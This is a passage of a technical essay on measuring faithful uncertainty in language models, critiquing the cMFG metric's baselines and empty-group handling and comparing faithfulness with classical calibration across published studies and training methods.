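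In 2025, Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 16 models on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. The datasets covered trivia, science, mathematics, common sense and the detection of false statements. They used an ordinary prompt and four short additions asking the model to express its uncertainty. The table shows averages over the ten datasets for seven of the models. The last column uses whichever prompt scored highest on each dataset.

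| Model | Ordinary prompt | Best prompt for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Across all 16 models, the average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 with the ordinary prompt and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best one. The second range is optimistic because Liu and colleagues chose the prompts after seeing the scores. OLMo 2 7B, for instance, averaged at most 0.56 with any single prompt. The exact wording of the request made little consistent difference, and no prompt was best for every model.

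Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the 800 scores from the model's family, size, training and accuracy, and from the dataset and prompt. These factors accounted for 36.5 percent of the variation, and the typical prediction error was about 0.09. A difference of 0.03 or 0.05 between two models on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that one is more faithful than the other.

These models are old, and comparable scores for newer ones are scarce. In May 2026, Yona and colleagues reported scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current leading models but did not name the models. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* reports newer scores, but it evaluates reasoning traces using a modified version of cMFG, so those scores don't belong in the same table.

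### What uninformative hedging scores

Whether 0.62 is a good score depends on what a model could score without any information about its own confidence. Yona and colleagues put this baseline at 0.5, which they say a model gets by always sounding certain or by varying its decisiveness at random. Liu and colleagues accordingly describe scores below 0.5 as worse than random. In the 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues make the broader claim that 0.5 corresponds to decisiveness that is independent of confidence.

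That is true of some strategies but not of most. Suppose a model words every answer with the same decisiveness c, and its intrinsic confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Its cMFG is then 1 minus the average distance between c and a random point on that scale:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{cMFG}(c) &= 1 - \int_0^1 |c - v|\,dv \\ &= 1 - \frac{c^2 + (1-c)^2}{2} \end{aligned}$$

(This calculation, like the table below, follows from the definition of cMFG and does not come from a published source.)

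The score is 0.50 at c = 1, as Yona and colleagues say, but 0.75 at c = 0.5. A model that answered "maybe" to every question would therefore score higher than every average in the larger study and the best single result in the earlier one. People typically read "probably" as 70 percent, and a model that put it in front of every answer would score 0.71, also above Gemini Ultra's 0.70.

Random decisiveness also scores above 0.5 if the model picks its level evenly from 0 to 1. The average distance between two random points is then 1/3, so the score is 0.67. Yona and colleagues' figure of 0.5 would be right if "random" meant choosing 0 or 1 by coin toss. Any strategy that ignores confidence will score between 0.50 and 0.75, depending on how often it uses the middle of the scale.

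| How the model words its answers | cMFG | Rank correlation of S and B |
|---|---|---|
| Certain every time | 0.50 | undefined |
| Backwards: S = 1 − B | 0.50 | −1 |
| Right order, but only from 0.8 to 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Random level from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| "Probably" (0.7) every time | 0.71 | undefined |
| "Maybe" (0.5) every time | 0.75 | undefined |
| Certain if B is above 0.75, otherwise "maybe" | 0.81 | 0.75 |
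| Exact match: S = B | 1 | 1 |

Some of these scores are hard to accept as measures of faithfulness. A model that hedges most when it is most consistent gets 0.50, the same as one that never hedges, even though its hedges are misleading. The model in the third row reveals the exact order of its confidence, and a reader could learn to interpret it perfectly, yet it scores lower than random wording. The model in the seventh row hedges only when it should, but scores only 0.06 higher than a model that says "maybe" every time.

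In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues reject uniform hedging as uninformative and present faithful uncertainty as the remedy. But cMFG, the usual measure of faithful uncertainty, gives uniform hedging a higher score than nearly every real model has reached. ECE has the same problem with constant forecasts.

This doesn't overturn the 2024 finding that models didn't hedge under an ordinary prompt, since a score near 0.50 is what a model that never hedges should get. (The scores were slightly above 0.50 probably because of the grouping. With 20 repeats, B moves in steps of 0.05, and if each group includes its upper edge, a model that is always certain gets about 0.525.)

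The reported improvements are doubtful. A model that sounds certain about a random half of its answers and says "maybe" to the rest scores 0.625, which is as good as the best averages that Liu and colleagues report. A rise from 0.50 to 0.62 could therefore mean that the model has started to express its confidence or only that it has started to hedge. The weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence in the 2024 study points towards the second explanation. Even the 0.75 that the best prompts in *MetaFaith* achieved with GPT-4o-mini on PopQA is no higher than the score a model would get by saying "maybe" every time.

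### Empty and nearly empty groups

The baselines above assume that all ten groups contain answers, but often some are empty. On easy questions, a model may give the same answer almost every time, leaving the lower groups empty. The definition of cMFG doesn't specify how to handle empty groups. An evaluator can leave them out of the average or count them as zero, and this choice can affect the score more than the model's wording does. The table uses the example of a model whose answers all have B above 0.7, spread evenly over the top three groups.

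| | Certain every time | "Maybe" every time |
|---|---|---|
| All ten groups filled, for comparison | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Top three filled, empty groups skipped | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Top three filled, empty groups counted as zero | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Skipping the empty groups brings back the original problem of a consistent model getting a high score for sounding certain. Counting them as zero makes the model lose points for being consistent.

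Some of the scores in Liu and colleagues' study are very unlikely to have come from ten filled groups. If a reply makes one claim, its lowest possible score is the smaller of B and 1 − B. Averaged over ten filled groups, this gives a minimum cMFG of about 0.25, or 0.20 if every answer falls at the least favourable edge of its group. But Tulu 3 70B scored 0.13 on one dataset and OLMo 2 7B scored 0.08 on another. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 with all five prompts on HaluEval, a test of detecting false statements. Replies with several claims can score below this minimum, but most questions in these datasets call for a single answer.

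Liu and colleagues don't explain these scores, but they may have counted empty groups as zero. A model that always sounds certain would get 0.26 if only its top three groups had answers. Gemini got that score on a set of science exam questions, where it presumably often gave the same answer. All four Tulu models also tended to have lower cMFG on datasets where they were more accurate, which would happen if their answers were also more consistent on those datasets and left the lower groups empty. The judge may also have misread the short yes-or-no answers in some datasets, which would make B too low. The code is public, so someone could check.

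If empty groups counted as zero, the lowest averages partly reflect how confident the models were, an influence cMFG was supposed to remove. Some of the improvement from better prompts might then come from confidence being spread across more groups. Either way, including HaluEval affects the ranking of models. Without it, Gemini's average with the best prompts rises from 0.61 to 0.67, and it moves from just behind the leaders to first place.

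Nearly empty groups also make cMFG unstable. If a group contains one answer, that answer determines a tenth of the model's score, so misjudging a single hedge can move cMFG by several points. This is most likely in the low-confidence groups, where faithful hedging matters most. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* changed the measure partly because of this instability.

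### What to report beside cMFG

Since the baselines depend on which groups have answers, an evaluator should calculate them from the same answers as the model's score. This requires no new replies. The evaluator keeps every B, replaces every S with 1, and recalculates cMFG, then does the same with 0.5 and other constants. If the best constant scores 0.75 and the model scores 0.70, the model's hedges bring its wording no closer to its confidence than a single fixed phrase would. The evaluator should also report the number of answers in each group and the rule for empty groups.

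The top of the scale needs adjusting too, because sampling error in B lowers the score of even a perfectly faithful model. With 20 repeats and true rates of agreement spread evenly from 0 to 1, such a model would score about 0.93. The useful range is therefore roughly 0.75 to 0.93, much narrower than the 0.5 to 1 that readers of these papers might assume.

A rank correlation between S and B measures what cMFG misses, which is whether the model tends to sound more certain when its answers are more consistent. Uniform or random hedging can't produce a positive correlation. Unlike cMFG, however, rank correlation ignores the level of S. The model that only used wording between 0.8 and 1 has a perfect rank correlation, but a reader who took its words at face value would trust it far too much. Rank correlation also becomes unreliable when a model is sure of nearly everything, because most of the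 remaining variation in B is then sampling noise.

The correlation has to be calculated from individual answers. Liu and colleagues report 16 rank correlations, ranging from −0.22 to 0.65. Most are weak, and only two are clearly different from zero. But they calculated these from average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets, so the figures show whether a model hedges more on subjects where it is less consistent, not whether it hedges the right answers within a subject. That makes them weaker evidence against the models than they appear. A model could hedge the right trivia answers and still show no correlation across datasets. It could also show a strong correlation by hedging all its trivia answers and none of its arithmetic answers.

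An evaluator can also plot the average S in each group against B, as in a reliability diagram. A model that always sounds certain gives a flat line at the top, one that always says "maybe" gives a flat line in the middle, and a faithful one follows the diagonal.

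## Scoring the same answers both ways

An evaluator who has S and B for a set of answers needs only an answer key to check the same statements against the truth. The two checks can give opposite results, and a small example shows when.

### Four ways to state the same confidence

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them, its resampling agreement is 0.9 and it gets 80 percent right. On the other 50, its agreement is 0.5 and it gets 40 percent right. These are long-run rates, so luck plays no part. The answers stay the same, and only the stated confidence changes.

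| What the model states | Mean gap between S and B | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its agreement rate (0.9 and 0.5) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Its success rate (0.8 and 0.4) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 every time | 0.20 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 every time | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Neither faithfulness nor calibration implies the other. A model that states its agreement rate is perfectly faithful but overconfident by 10 points in both groups. If it states its success rates instead, it is perfectly calibrated but understates its agreement by 10 points. Saying 0.6 every time is also perfectly calibrated, because 60 of the 100 answers are right, but it is even less faithful.

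No statement can satisfy both standards on these questions, because a gap of zero requires S to equal B, and B is 10 points too high. If B had been calibrated, stating it would have met both standards. Even then, the model could have been calibrated without being faithful, by stating its overall accuracy every time.

The two measures conflict over only a small part of the scale. Suppose the model starts by sounding certain about everything and gradually lowers the confidence it expresses on the first 50 questions. Going from 1.0 to 0.9 brings S closer to both B and the success rate. Going from 0.9 to 0.8 improves calibration but reduces faithfulness, and below 0.8 both get worse. A model that sounds far too certain can therefore improve on both measures at first by expressing less confidence.

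Stating 0.9 and 0.5 gives an AUROC of 0.71, the same as stating 0.8 and 0.4, so recalibration could turn the first policy into the second. Recalibration requires an answer key, whereas finding the agreement rates only requires sampling more replies.

### How much miscalibration faithfulness allows

Although neither property implies the other, they are linked. If a model's statements stay close to B, and B is close to the success rate, the statements can't usually be far from the success rate. This can be made exact under one condition, which is that S says nothing about correctness beyond what B already says:

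$$E[Y \mid S, B] = E[Y \mid B]$$

Write m(B) for the success rate at each level of intrinsic confidence, so that m(0.9) = 0.8 in the example. Now take all the claims that the model states with the same confidence, S. Under the condition, their success rate is the average of m(B) over those claims, and its distance from S splits into two parts:

$$E[Y \mid S] - S = E[m(B) - B \mid S] + E[B - S \mid S]$$

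The first part is the miscalibration of B, and the second is the unfaithfulness of S. Within each part, positive and negative errors may cancel, which can only make the total smaller. Taking absolute values and averaging over all claims gives

$$\underbrace{E\big|E[Y \mid S] - S\big|}_{\text{calibration error of } S} \;\le\; \underbrace{E|S - B|}_{\text{mean gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{E|m(B) - B|}_{\text{calibration error of } B}$$

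The calibration error of B is 0.10 in the example. For the model that always sounds certain, the limit is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, which equals its ECE. The two errors add in full because the confidence it expresses is higher than its agreement rate, which is higher than its success rate. For the model that always says 0.6, the limit is 0.30 and the ECE is zero. The inequality gives no limit in the other direction, so a low ECE does not show that the gap is small.

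The condition can't be dropped. Suppose B is 0.5 on every question and half the answers are right, so B is perfectly calibrated, but the model uses a cue that resampling misses and states 0.6 for every right answer and 0.4 for every wrong one. The mean gap is 0.1, so the limit would be 0.1. But the ECE is 0.4, because every answer stated at 0.6 is right and every answer stated at 0.4 is wrong. If the cue were misleading and the two stated values were swapped, the ECE would be 0.6.

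The version with the helpful cue is an odd case to call a failure. Its Brier score is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for stating B, and it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Its ECE is high only because the model is too timid about what it has noticed. The Brier score obeys a similar limit that needs no condition at all, because it compares S with the outcome on each claim separately:

$$\sqrt{\text{Brier}(S)} \;\le\; \sqrt{E(S-B)^2} + \sqrt{\text{Brier}(B)}$$

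With the misleading cue, this gives at most 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, or a Brier score of at most 0.36, which is exactly the model's score. An evaluator who knows that a model is nearly faithful can therefore bound its Brier score more safely than its ECE.

### Whether the terms are small in practice

The limit is useful only if B is reasonably calibrated, and sometimes B is poorly calibrated. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares agreement among repeated answers with whether the most common answer is correct. The correlation was positive in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark but never above 0.6. When at least 80 percent of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. If GPT-4.1 had faithfully stated this agreement as its confidence, it would have claimed to be at least 80 percent confident in answers that were right 52 percent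 of the time.

The condition on S is doubtful too. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) asked three open reasoning models for an answer and a percentage confidence on 17 sets of questions. They then compared agreement alone with the plain average of agreement and stated confidence as predictors of whether the most common answer was right. Adding S helped, which it shouldn't have if S carried no information beyond B.

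| AUROC | Agreement, 2 replies | With stated confidence | Agreement, 8 replies | With stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.842 | 0.794 | 0.884 |
| Other science and engineering | 0.666 | 0.802 | 0.755 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.633 | 0.749 | 0.713 | 0.770 |

Adding stated confidence helped in all three areas. In mathematics, two replies with percentages did better than eight replies without them. Some of this gain is an artefact of a crude estimate, since agreement between two replies can only be 0.5 or 1, and almost anything that breaks the ties will raise the AUROC. The benefit shrinks as replies are added, for example from 0.136 to 0.065 in the sciences. It might disappear with hundreds of replies, in which case S would only have been compensating for noise in B. But evaluators work with 10 or 20 replies, and at that number they can't assume the condition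 holds.

(Breaking the condition doesn't have to break the limit. It only removes the guarantee.)

Del and colleagues chose AUROC because stated percentages are often on the wrong scale and agreement takes only a few values. Their results therefore show how well S and B rank answers, but not whether either is calibrated.

### Calibration seen from the inside

Statisticians studied the relation between honest opinion and calibration long before language models existed. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent, and who updates them as outcomes arrive, must herself be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. For example, if she sincerely gives each of 100 events a probability of 0.7, she expects about 70 of them to happen.

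This holds however wrong her opinions are. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory and reports it sincerely expects to be proved right. Faithful reporting and calibrated reporting therefore look the same to the speaker, and she would have to check her reports against outcomes to tell them apart.

Dawid's theorem gives no reason to expect a language model's B to be calibrated. The theorem is about a forecaster's expectations of her own calibration, and it assumes coherent probabilities and regular feedback. Resampling agreement may not be coherent across differently worded questions, and a model answering trivia questions usually gets no feedback on its earlier answers.

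*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run without knowing anything about the process that produces the outcomes. She follows a rule that uses only past forecasts and results and picks the next forecast partly at random. The rule works for any sequence of wet and dry days, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the rule but can't predict the random draws. The randomness is essential because an opponent who could predict her forecasts could make it rain whenever she gave less than a 50 percent chance of rain and keep it dry otherwise, and every forecast would be off by at least 50 points.

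Such a forecaster is calibrated, but she has no opinion about the weather that her forecasts could faithfully express. A chatbot can't follow the rule in conversation because nobody tells it after each reply whether it was right. But a developer does something similar when adjusting a model's percentages until they match an answer key, and the match is not evidence that the percentages reflect anything inside the model.

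### What the 2025 correlations measure

These arguments show that a model can have one property without the other, but how often this happens in real models is an empirical question. For each of 16 models, Liu and colleagues correlated cMFG with ECE and with the Brier score across datasets and prompts. They report weak to moderate correlations, with absolute values below 0.25 "in most settings", and conclude that faithfulness and factuality capture distinct aspects of calibration.

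Their ECE and Brier score, however, compare intrinsic confidence with accuracy. The correlations therefore relate the match between S and B to the match between B and Y. They don't involve the calibration of what the models said, S against Y, so whether they were all zero or all close to one, they wouldn't show whether models that speak faithfully also speak accurately about their chances of being right.

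The summary of the correlations is also somewhat generous:

| Correlation of cMFG with | Below 0.25 in size | Positive | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of intrinsic confidence | 9 of 16 models | 13 of 16 | −0.31 to 0.58 |
| Brier score of intrinsic confidence | 7 of 16 models | 16 of 16 | 0.04 to 0.66 |

Half of the 32 correlations are below 0.25. The signs are more striking than the sizes. Lower ECE and Brier scores are better, so a positive correlation means that a model tended to score higher on faithfulness where its intrinsic confidence was a worse guide to whether its answers were correct.

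The difficulty of the questions may explain much of this apparent trade-off. GPT-4o-mini and the four Tulu models had lower cMFG on datasets where they were more accurate, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.61. Brier scores also tend to be lower on easy questions. Those five models have five of the seven highest correlations between cMFG and the Brier score. Difficulty doesn't explain every case, since Qwen2.5 7B had higher cMFG on easier datasets, yet its cMFG still had a correlation of 0.60 with the Brier score. The published p-values are consistent with about 50 points per model, from ten datasets under five prompts. Five results from one dataset aren't independent, so the p-values make the correlations look more certain than they are.

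Liu and Cohan report a related result for newer models, correlating the average intrinsic confidence behind each hedge with cMFG across datasets. The correlation ranged from −0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.68 for the smallest Qwen3 model, and was negative for eight of 13 models. This again concerns B and doesn't measure the calibration of the hedges themselves.

Liu and colleagues scored decisiveness, intrinsic confidence and correctness for the same answers, so they had the data for the missing comparison. A rough version is easy to work out for the ordinary prompt, where the models nearly always sounded certain. If S is always 1, the ECE of the statements is the share of wrong answers, so a model that was right 95 percent of the time would have an ECE of 0.05, and one that was right 20 percent of the time would have 0.80. With all ten groups filled, both would still have a cMFG of about 0.5.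 For models that don't hedge, cMFG and the calibration of statements are therefore unrelated almost by construction.

The plain mean gap behaves differently from cMFG. When S is always 1, the mean gap equals one minus the average of B, and the ECE of the statements equals one minus accuracy, so the two scores differ only by the difference between average agreement and accuracy. In the four-policy example, average agreement is 0.7 and accuracy is 0.6, so the mean gap is 0.30 and the ECE is 0.40. An evaluator who wants to know whether faithfulness and calibration go together should therefore not rely on cMFG alone.

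### Whether calibration methods damage faithfulness

Liu and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that existing methods for factual calibration harm faithful calibration. They tried three methods on four models and four datasets, always with a prompt that asked for hedges:

- Temperature scaling fits a single number on questions with known answers, so that confidence matches accuracy better. Liu and colleagues chose the value with the lowest ECE on 1,000 questions.
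- Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) prompts a model to set out relevant facts and reflect on them before the evaluator extracts a confidence.
- Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) estimates uncertainty from the model's token probabilities, and gives less weight to tokens that matter little to the meaning.

| Method | cMFG across the 16 tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51–0.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.47–0.69 |
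| FaR | 0.17–0.29 |
| SAR | 0.10–0.17 |

The evidence for the claim is the large drops in cMFG with FaR and SAR. Temperature scaling doesn't support the claim, because it raised cMFG in eight of the 16 tests, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in three.

A drop in cMFG can come from a change in S or B, but only a change in S would mean that a model had begun to express itself less faithfully. SAR calculates a number from an existing reply without changing it, so the wording can't have caused the drop. Liu and colleagues probably used SAR's estimate as B in place of resampling agreement, although they don't explain how SAR enters the score.

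Their own comparison of estimators supports this reading. The last column gives its PopQA results for reply probability, with the prompt that asked for hedges:

| Model | Resampling agreement | SAR | Reply probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

For the three open models, SAR gives almost the same scores as reply probability, and nobody would call reply probability a calibration method that had harmed the model. Both estimates use token probabilities, and both seem to produce values of B that don't suit the formula. SAR measures uncertainty, so its values have to be reversed and rescaled before they are subtracted from S. Scores of 0.10 to 0.17 are also too low for single-claim replies spread over all ten groups, so SAR's values may have fallen into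 only one or two groups, with the empty ones counted as zero.

FaR is harder to judge because it changes the prompt, which could change the answers, the wording, the agreement among repeats and the confidence that the evaluator extracts. The published scores don't separate these effects. To separate them, an evaluator would need to report average S and average B with and without FaR, measuring B by resampling in both cases.

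So the experiment doesn't show that calibrating a model's language makes it less faithful, and the four-policy example suggests that calibration would often make it more faithful. If a model that always sounds certain stated its success rates instead, its ECE would fall from 0.40 to zero and its mean gap from 0.30 to 0.10.

GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers are one exception. Where agreement is at least 0.8, a model that sounds certain has a gap of at most 0.2. If it stated the true success rate of 0.52 instead, the gap would be at least 0.28. In general, stating the success rate instead of certainty makes a model less faithful when B is closer to 1 than to the success rate. This happens when the model repeats its errors very consistently, which is also when a reader most needs the warning.

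### Studies with all three quantities

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) comes closest to comparing S, B and Y directly. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and tested five small Qwen2.5 models on trivia and mathematics. For S, each model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and the researchers gave each label a fixed probability. For B, they sampled ten answers at temperature 0.8 and measured agreement. They also trained a probe to predict, before the model began its answer, whether its answers would disagree.

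All three signals were available for 842 questions, of which the models got 28 percent right:

| Signal | ECE (10 bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Resampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE of the signals, and agreement has the worst. Their order reverses under the Brier score because agreement has twice the resolution of stated confidence. A constant forecast of 28 percent would have a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence lowers that score by about 15 percent, and agreement lowers it by about 28 percent. The probe's ECE rises from 0.034 to 0.050 when it is calculated with 15 bins instead of ten.

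The ECE figures appear to be for signals that the researchers had first recalibrated on separate questions, so the low ECE for stated confidence doesn't mean that the models described their chances well. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, recalibrated stated confidence never went above 0.5. It stayed near the average success rate, much like the model that gives 0.6 every time. Before recalibration, stated confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.086 with the other signals. These statements could therefore pass a test of classical calibration after recalibration while giving almost no information about how consistently the model would answer.

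Ghosh and colleagues also found that S was unstable across prompts. When they asked for a number from 0 to 100, 87 percent of the replies were 90 or higher. These numbers had a rank correlation of 0.126 with the five labels for the same questions. A third prompt offered one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. Answering then has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model acting on a stated confidence of 90 or more should never pass. But models passed in 27 percent of the cases where they had stated 90 or more. It is hard to assess whether S matches B when three reasonable ways of obtaining S disagree this much.

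The models have at most 7 billion parameters and date from 2024, so larger and newer ones may be more consistent. The 842 questions come from only ten of the 30 combinations of model and task, the ones in which every signal passed the researchers' checks. The study has S, B and Y for the same questions, but its main results compare S and B separately with Y. It reports the correlation between S and B but not the average gap between them.

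Other work measures faithful calibration or classical calibration, but not both. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* collects stated confidence and agreement for the same answers and, like Del and colleagues, averages them, but treats both as estimates of correctness. Eikema and colleagues report cMFG and accuracy, but no calibration error for the hedges. Yeh and colleagues report improvements of up to 66 percent in "faithfulness" and 58 percent in calibration. Both of their measures compare wording with truth, so the results can't show whether faithful and classical calibration improve together.

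*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that Miao and Ungar found a calibration signal and the confidence a model will state along two directions in its activations that are at right angles. If so, a model could hold information about its chances of being right that has little effect on the number it gives. However, a linear probe can find a direction that the model doesn't use, so the stronger test is to change one signal and see whether the other changes too.

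## Training or prompting for one property and watching the other

Correlations across datasets are weak evidence about whether faithful and classical calibration are distinct, because question difficulty can affect both at once. Researchers learn more by changing one and measuring the other. If a model becomes more faithful but its stated confidence matches its accuracy no better than before, or the reverse, the two properties are distinct in practice.

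Such a test has to show whether the model's stated confidence or the consistency of its answers changed. Suppose a model says "1961" with complete certainty but gives that year in only 65 percent of its replies. It can close the gap of 0.35 by stating 65 percent confidence, or by learning to answer 1961 every time without changing its wording. Either change gives a perfect faithfulness score.

### Prompts that ask a model to reflect on its confidence

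Liu and colleagues developed a method called MetaFaith that changes only the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. They use a "master prompt" to have one model write instructions based on metacognition, people's ability to monitor their own thinking. The instructions tell the model under test to reflect on its confidence and express any doubt in its answer. The method needs no answer key or access to the model's weights. They tested it on 14 models and ten datasets, and a single prompt can be used for all the datasets.

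They report an improvement in faithfulness of up to 61 percent, presumably relative to the model's earlier score. A model that started at 0.45 would then reach 0.72, slightly below the 0.75 it could get by always saying "maybe". They also report that human annotators preferred the new replies in 83 percent of comparisons, though they describe the alternative as the original replies in their abstract and as replies to a simple request for uncertainty in their introduction. People's preferences don't measure faithfulness, because nobody can tell from a single reply how often the model would repeat it.

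*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* includes a retest of the method on four small models. Faithfulness rose by 0.07 to 0.12, or 12 to 22 percent of the starting score, and accuracy fell by three or four percentage points in every case. The prompt therefore changed some of the answers as well as their wording, and B may have moved too. The retest doesn't give separate averages for S and B, so the improvement could have come from either. (The paper's appendix also lists the original models among those that received the metacognitive prompt, which makes it unclear what the comparison changed.)

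Steering changes a model's wording by shifting its activations, as it writes, along a direction that distinguishes hedged from plain wording. Ji and colleagues used it in 2025 to bring a model's verbal uncertainty closer to its internal uncertainty. In principle, steering could change S alone, but it can also change the answer. It also requires open weights and probes trained in advance, which makes it harder to apply to new kinds of questions.

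### Fine-tuning on hedges that match agreement

Eikema and colleagues trained models to hedge according to how often their own replies agree, a method they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT). The method doesn't require knowing the right answers. They sampled ten replies to each of 5,654 PopQA questions. For each reply, they calculated the share of the other nine that didn't contradict it and used that share to choose a hedge from a fixed scale. If six of the nine were compatible, the share was 0.67 and the hedge was "likely". If none were, the hedge was "impossible". They either had another model work the hedge into the sentence or added a stock phrase such as "It is likely" at the end, then fine-tuned the original model on the hedged replies.

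They tested the method on three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On new PopQA questions, cMFG rose from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79 when the hedges were part of the sentence, and to 0.59–0.73 when they came at the end. The largest model, OLMo 2 13B, also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of trivia questions that it hadn't been trained on.

A model that always said "maybe" would get close to these scores, but the trained models' hedges were more useful because they varied with the models' agreement rates. Eikema and colleagues counted how often OLMo 2 13B used each hedge on PopQA. Randomly reassigning those hedges among the answers would have given a cMFG of about 0.63, taking the middle of each hedge's confidence range as S and assuming that all ten groups contain answers. The actual score was 0.78, so the hedges followed the model's agreement rates to a considerable extent.

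The same counts allow a rough check of classical calibration, which Eikema and colleagues didn't measure. Before training, almost all of the model's answers were worded as certain but only 24 percent were right, for an ECE of about 0.76. After training, its average stated confidence was about 0.29 and its accuracy was 22 percent. The ECE was then at least 0.07 and at most just under 0.5, the value it would have if the right answers carried the least confident hedges. Training aimed entirely at B therefore brought the model's stated confidence much closer to its accuracy, as expected from the four-policy example for a model that starts out far too certain.

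Some of the resulting replies are odd. More than half of the model's answers included the hedge "impossible" or "almost impossible". When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." The hedge may match a low agreement rate, but most readers would take the reply as a denial rather than the model's best guess, and "I don't know" would be more helpful.

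Eikema and colleagues also checked whether training had changed the model's answers along with its wording. They sampled 20 replies per question before and after training, grouped them by meaning and calculated the total variation distance between the two sets:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |p_g - q_g|$$

Here p_g and q_g are the shares of replies in group g before and after training. If the share giving 1961 fell from 0.65 to 0.55 and the share giving 1962 rose from 0.20 to 0.30, the distance would be 0.10. Two samples from the same model also differ by chance, so Eikema and colleagues measured that distance as a baseline. The distance between the trained model's answers and the original's was only slightly larger than this baseline. With the hedge at the end, training changed the answers less than giving the original model a different prompt did. Most of the improvement in faithfulness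 must therefore have come from S.

This check covered only OLMo 2 13B on PopQA. Accuracy on the three sets of trivia questions fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. In the retest on ten datasets, which included mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, FUT left the accuracy of two models unchanged but reduced Qwen3-8B's from 55 to 38 percent and Qwen3-1.7B's from 49 to 32 percent. A model that learned to hedge on short trivia questions may answer other kinds of questions differently, so B could have changed considerably in those tests.

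### Training and rewriting against the truth

Other methods use correctness as the target. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several replies, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* credits Damani and colleagues (2026) with using a reward based on the Brier score to improve calibration. Others, including Stangel and colleagues (2025), have also used calibration measures as rewards.

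As noted earlier, the Brier score alone would reward a model for giving wrong answers with zero confidence. A simple remedy is to add a point for each correct answer:

$$R = Y - (S-Y)^2$$

If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states s, the expected reward is

$$E[R] = p^2 - (s-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when the model states p, so honest reporting scores highest. The first term favours the answer most likely to be right. If 1961 has a 0.65 probability of being right and 1962 has a 0.20 probability, answering 1961 with a stated probability of 0.65 scores 0.42, while answering 1962 with a stated probability of 0.20 scores 0.04.

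This reward can make a model calibrated without making it more faithful. Suppose a model always sounds certain, its most probable answer has an agreement rate of 0.65, and such answers are right 65 percent of the time. When it gives that answer, its ECE and the gap between S and B are both 0.35. The policy with the highest expected reward is to give the most probable answer every time and state a confidence of 0.65. The ECE then falls to zero because the stated confidence matches the accuracy, but B rises to 1 because the answer never varies, so the gap between S and B is still 0.35.

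Real training may stop well short of this theoretical limit. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which would keep B below 1. An evaluator would need to measure a model's agreement rates before and after training to find out how far it has moved.

Yeh and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the model alone and rewriting its replies. They first estimate how confident a reply sounds to different readers and represent the result as a Beta distribution. Using questions with known answers, they fit a curve that adjusts the distribution's average to match accuracy, a method called Platt scaling:

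$$\mu' = \sigma\big(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\big)$$

Here μ is the original average, μ′ is the adjusted one, and w and b are the fitted numbers. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and σ turns it back into a probability. If w = 1 and b = −1, an average of 0.80 becomes 0.60. The software then searches a list for hedges that readers interpret as about the adjusted average, and another model rewrites the reply to include them.

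Yeh and colleagues tested five open models on three benchmarks covering academic knowledge, reading comprehension and common misconceptions. Calibration improved by at most 58 percent, presumably measured as a reduction in the original error, so an ECE of 0.20 would fall to about 0.08. The best results come from questions similar to those used to fit the curve. Since their "faithfulness" compares wording with truth, as calibration does, the method has only one target.

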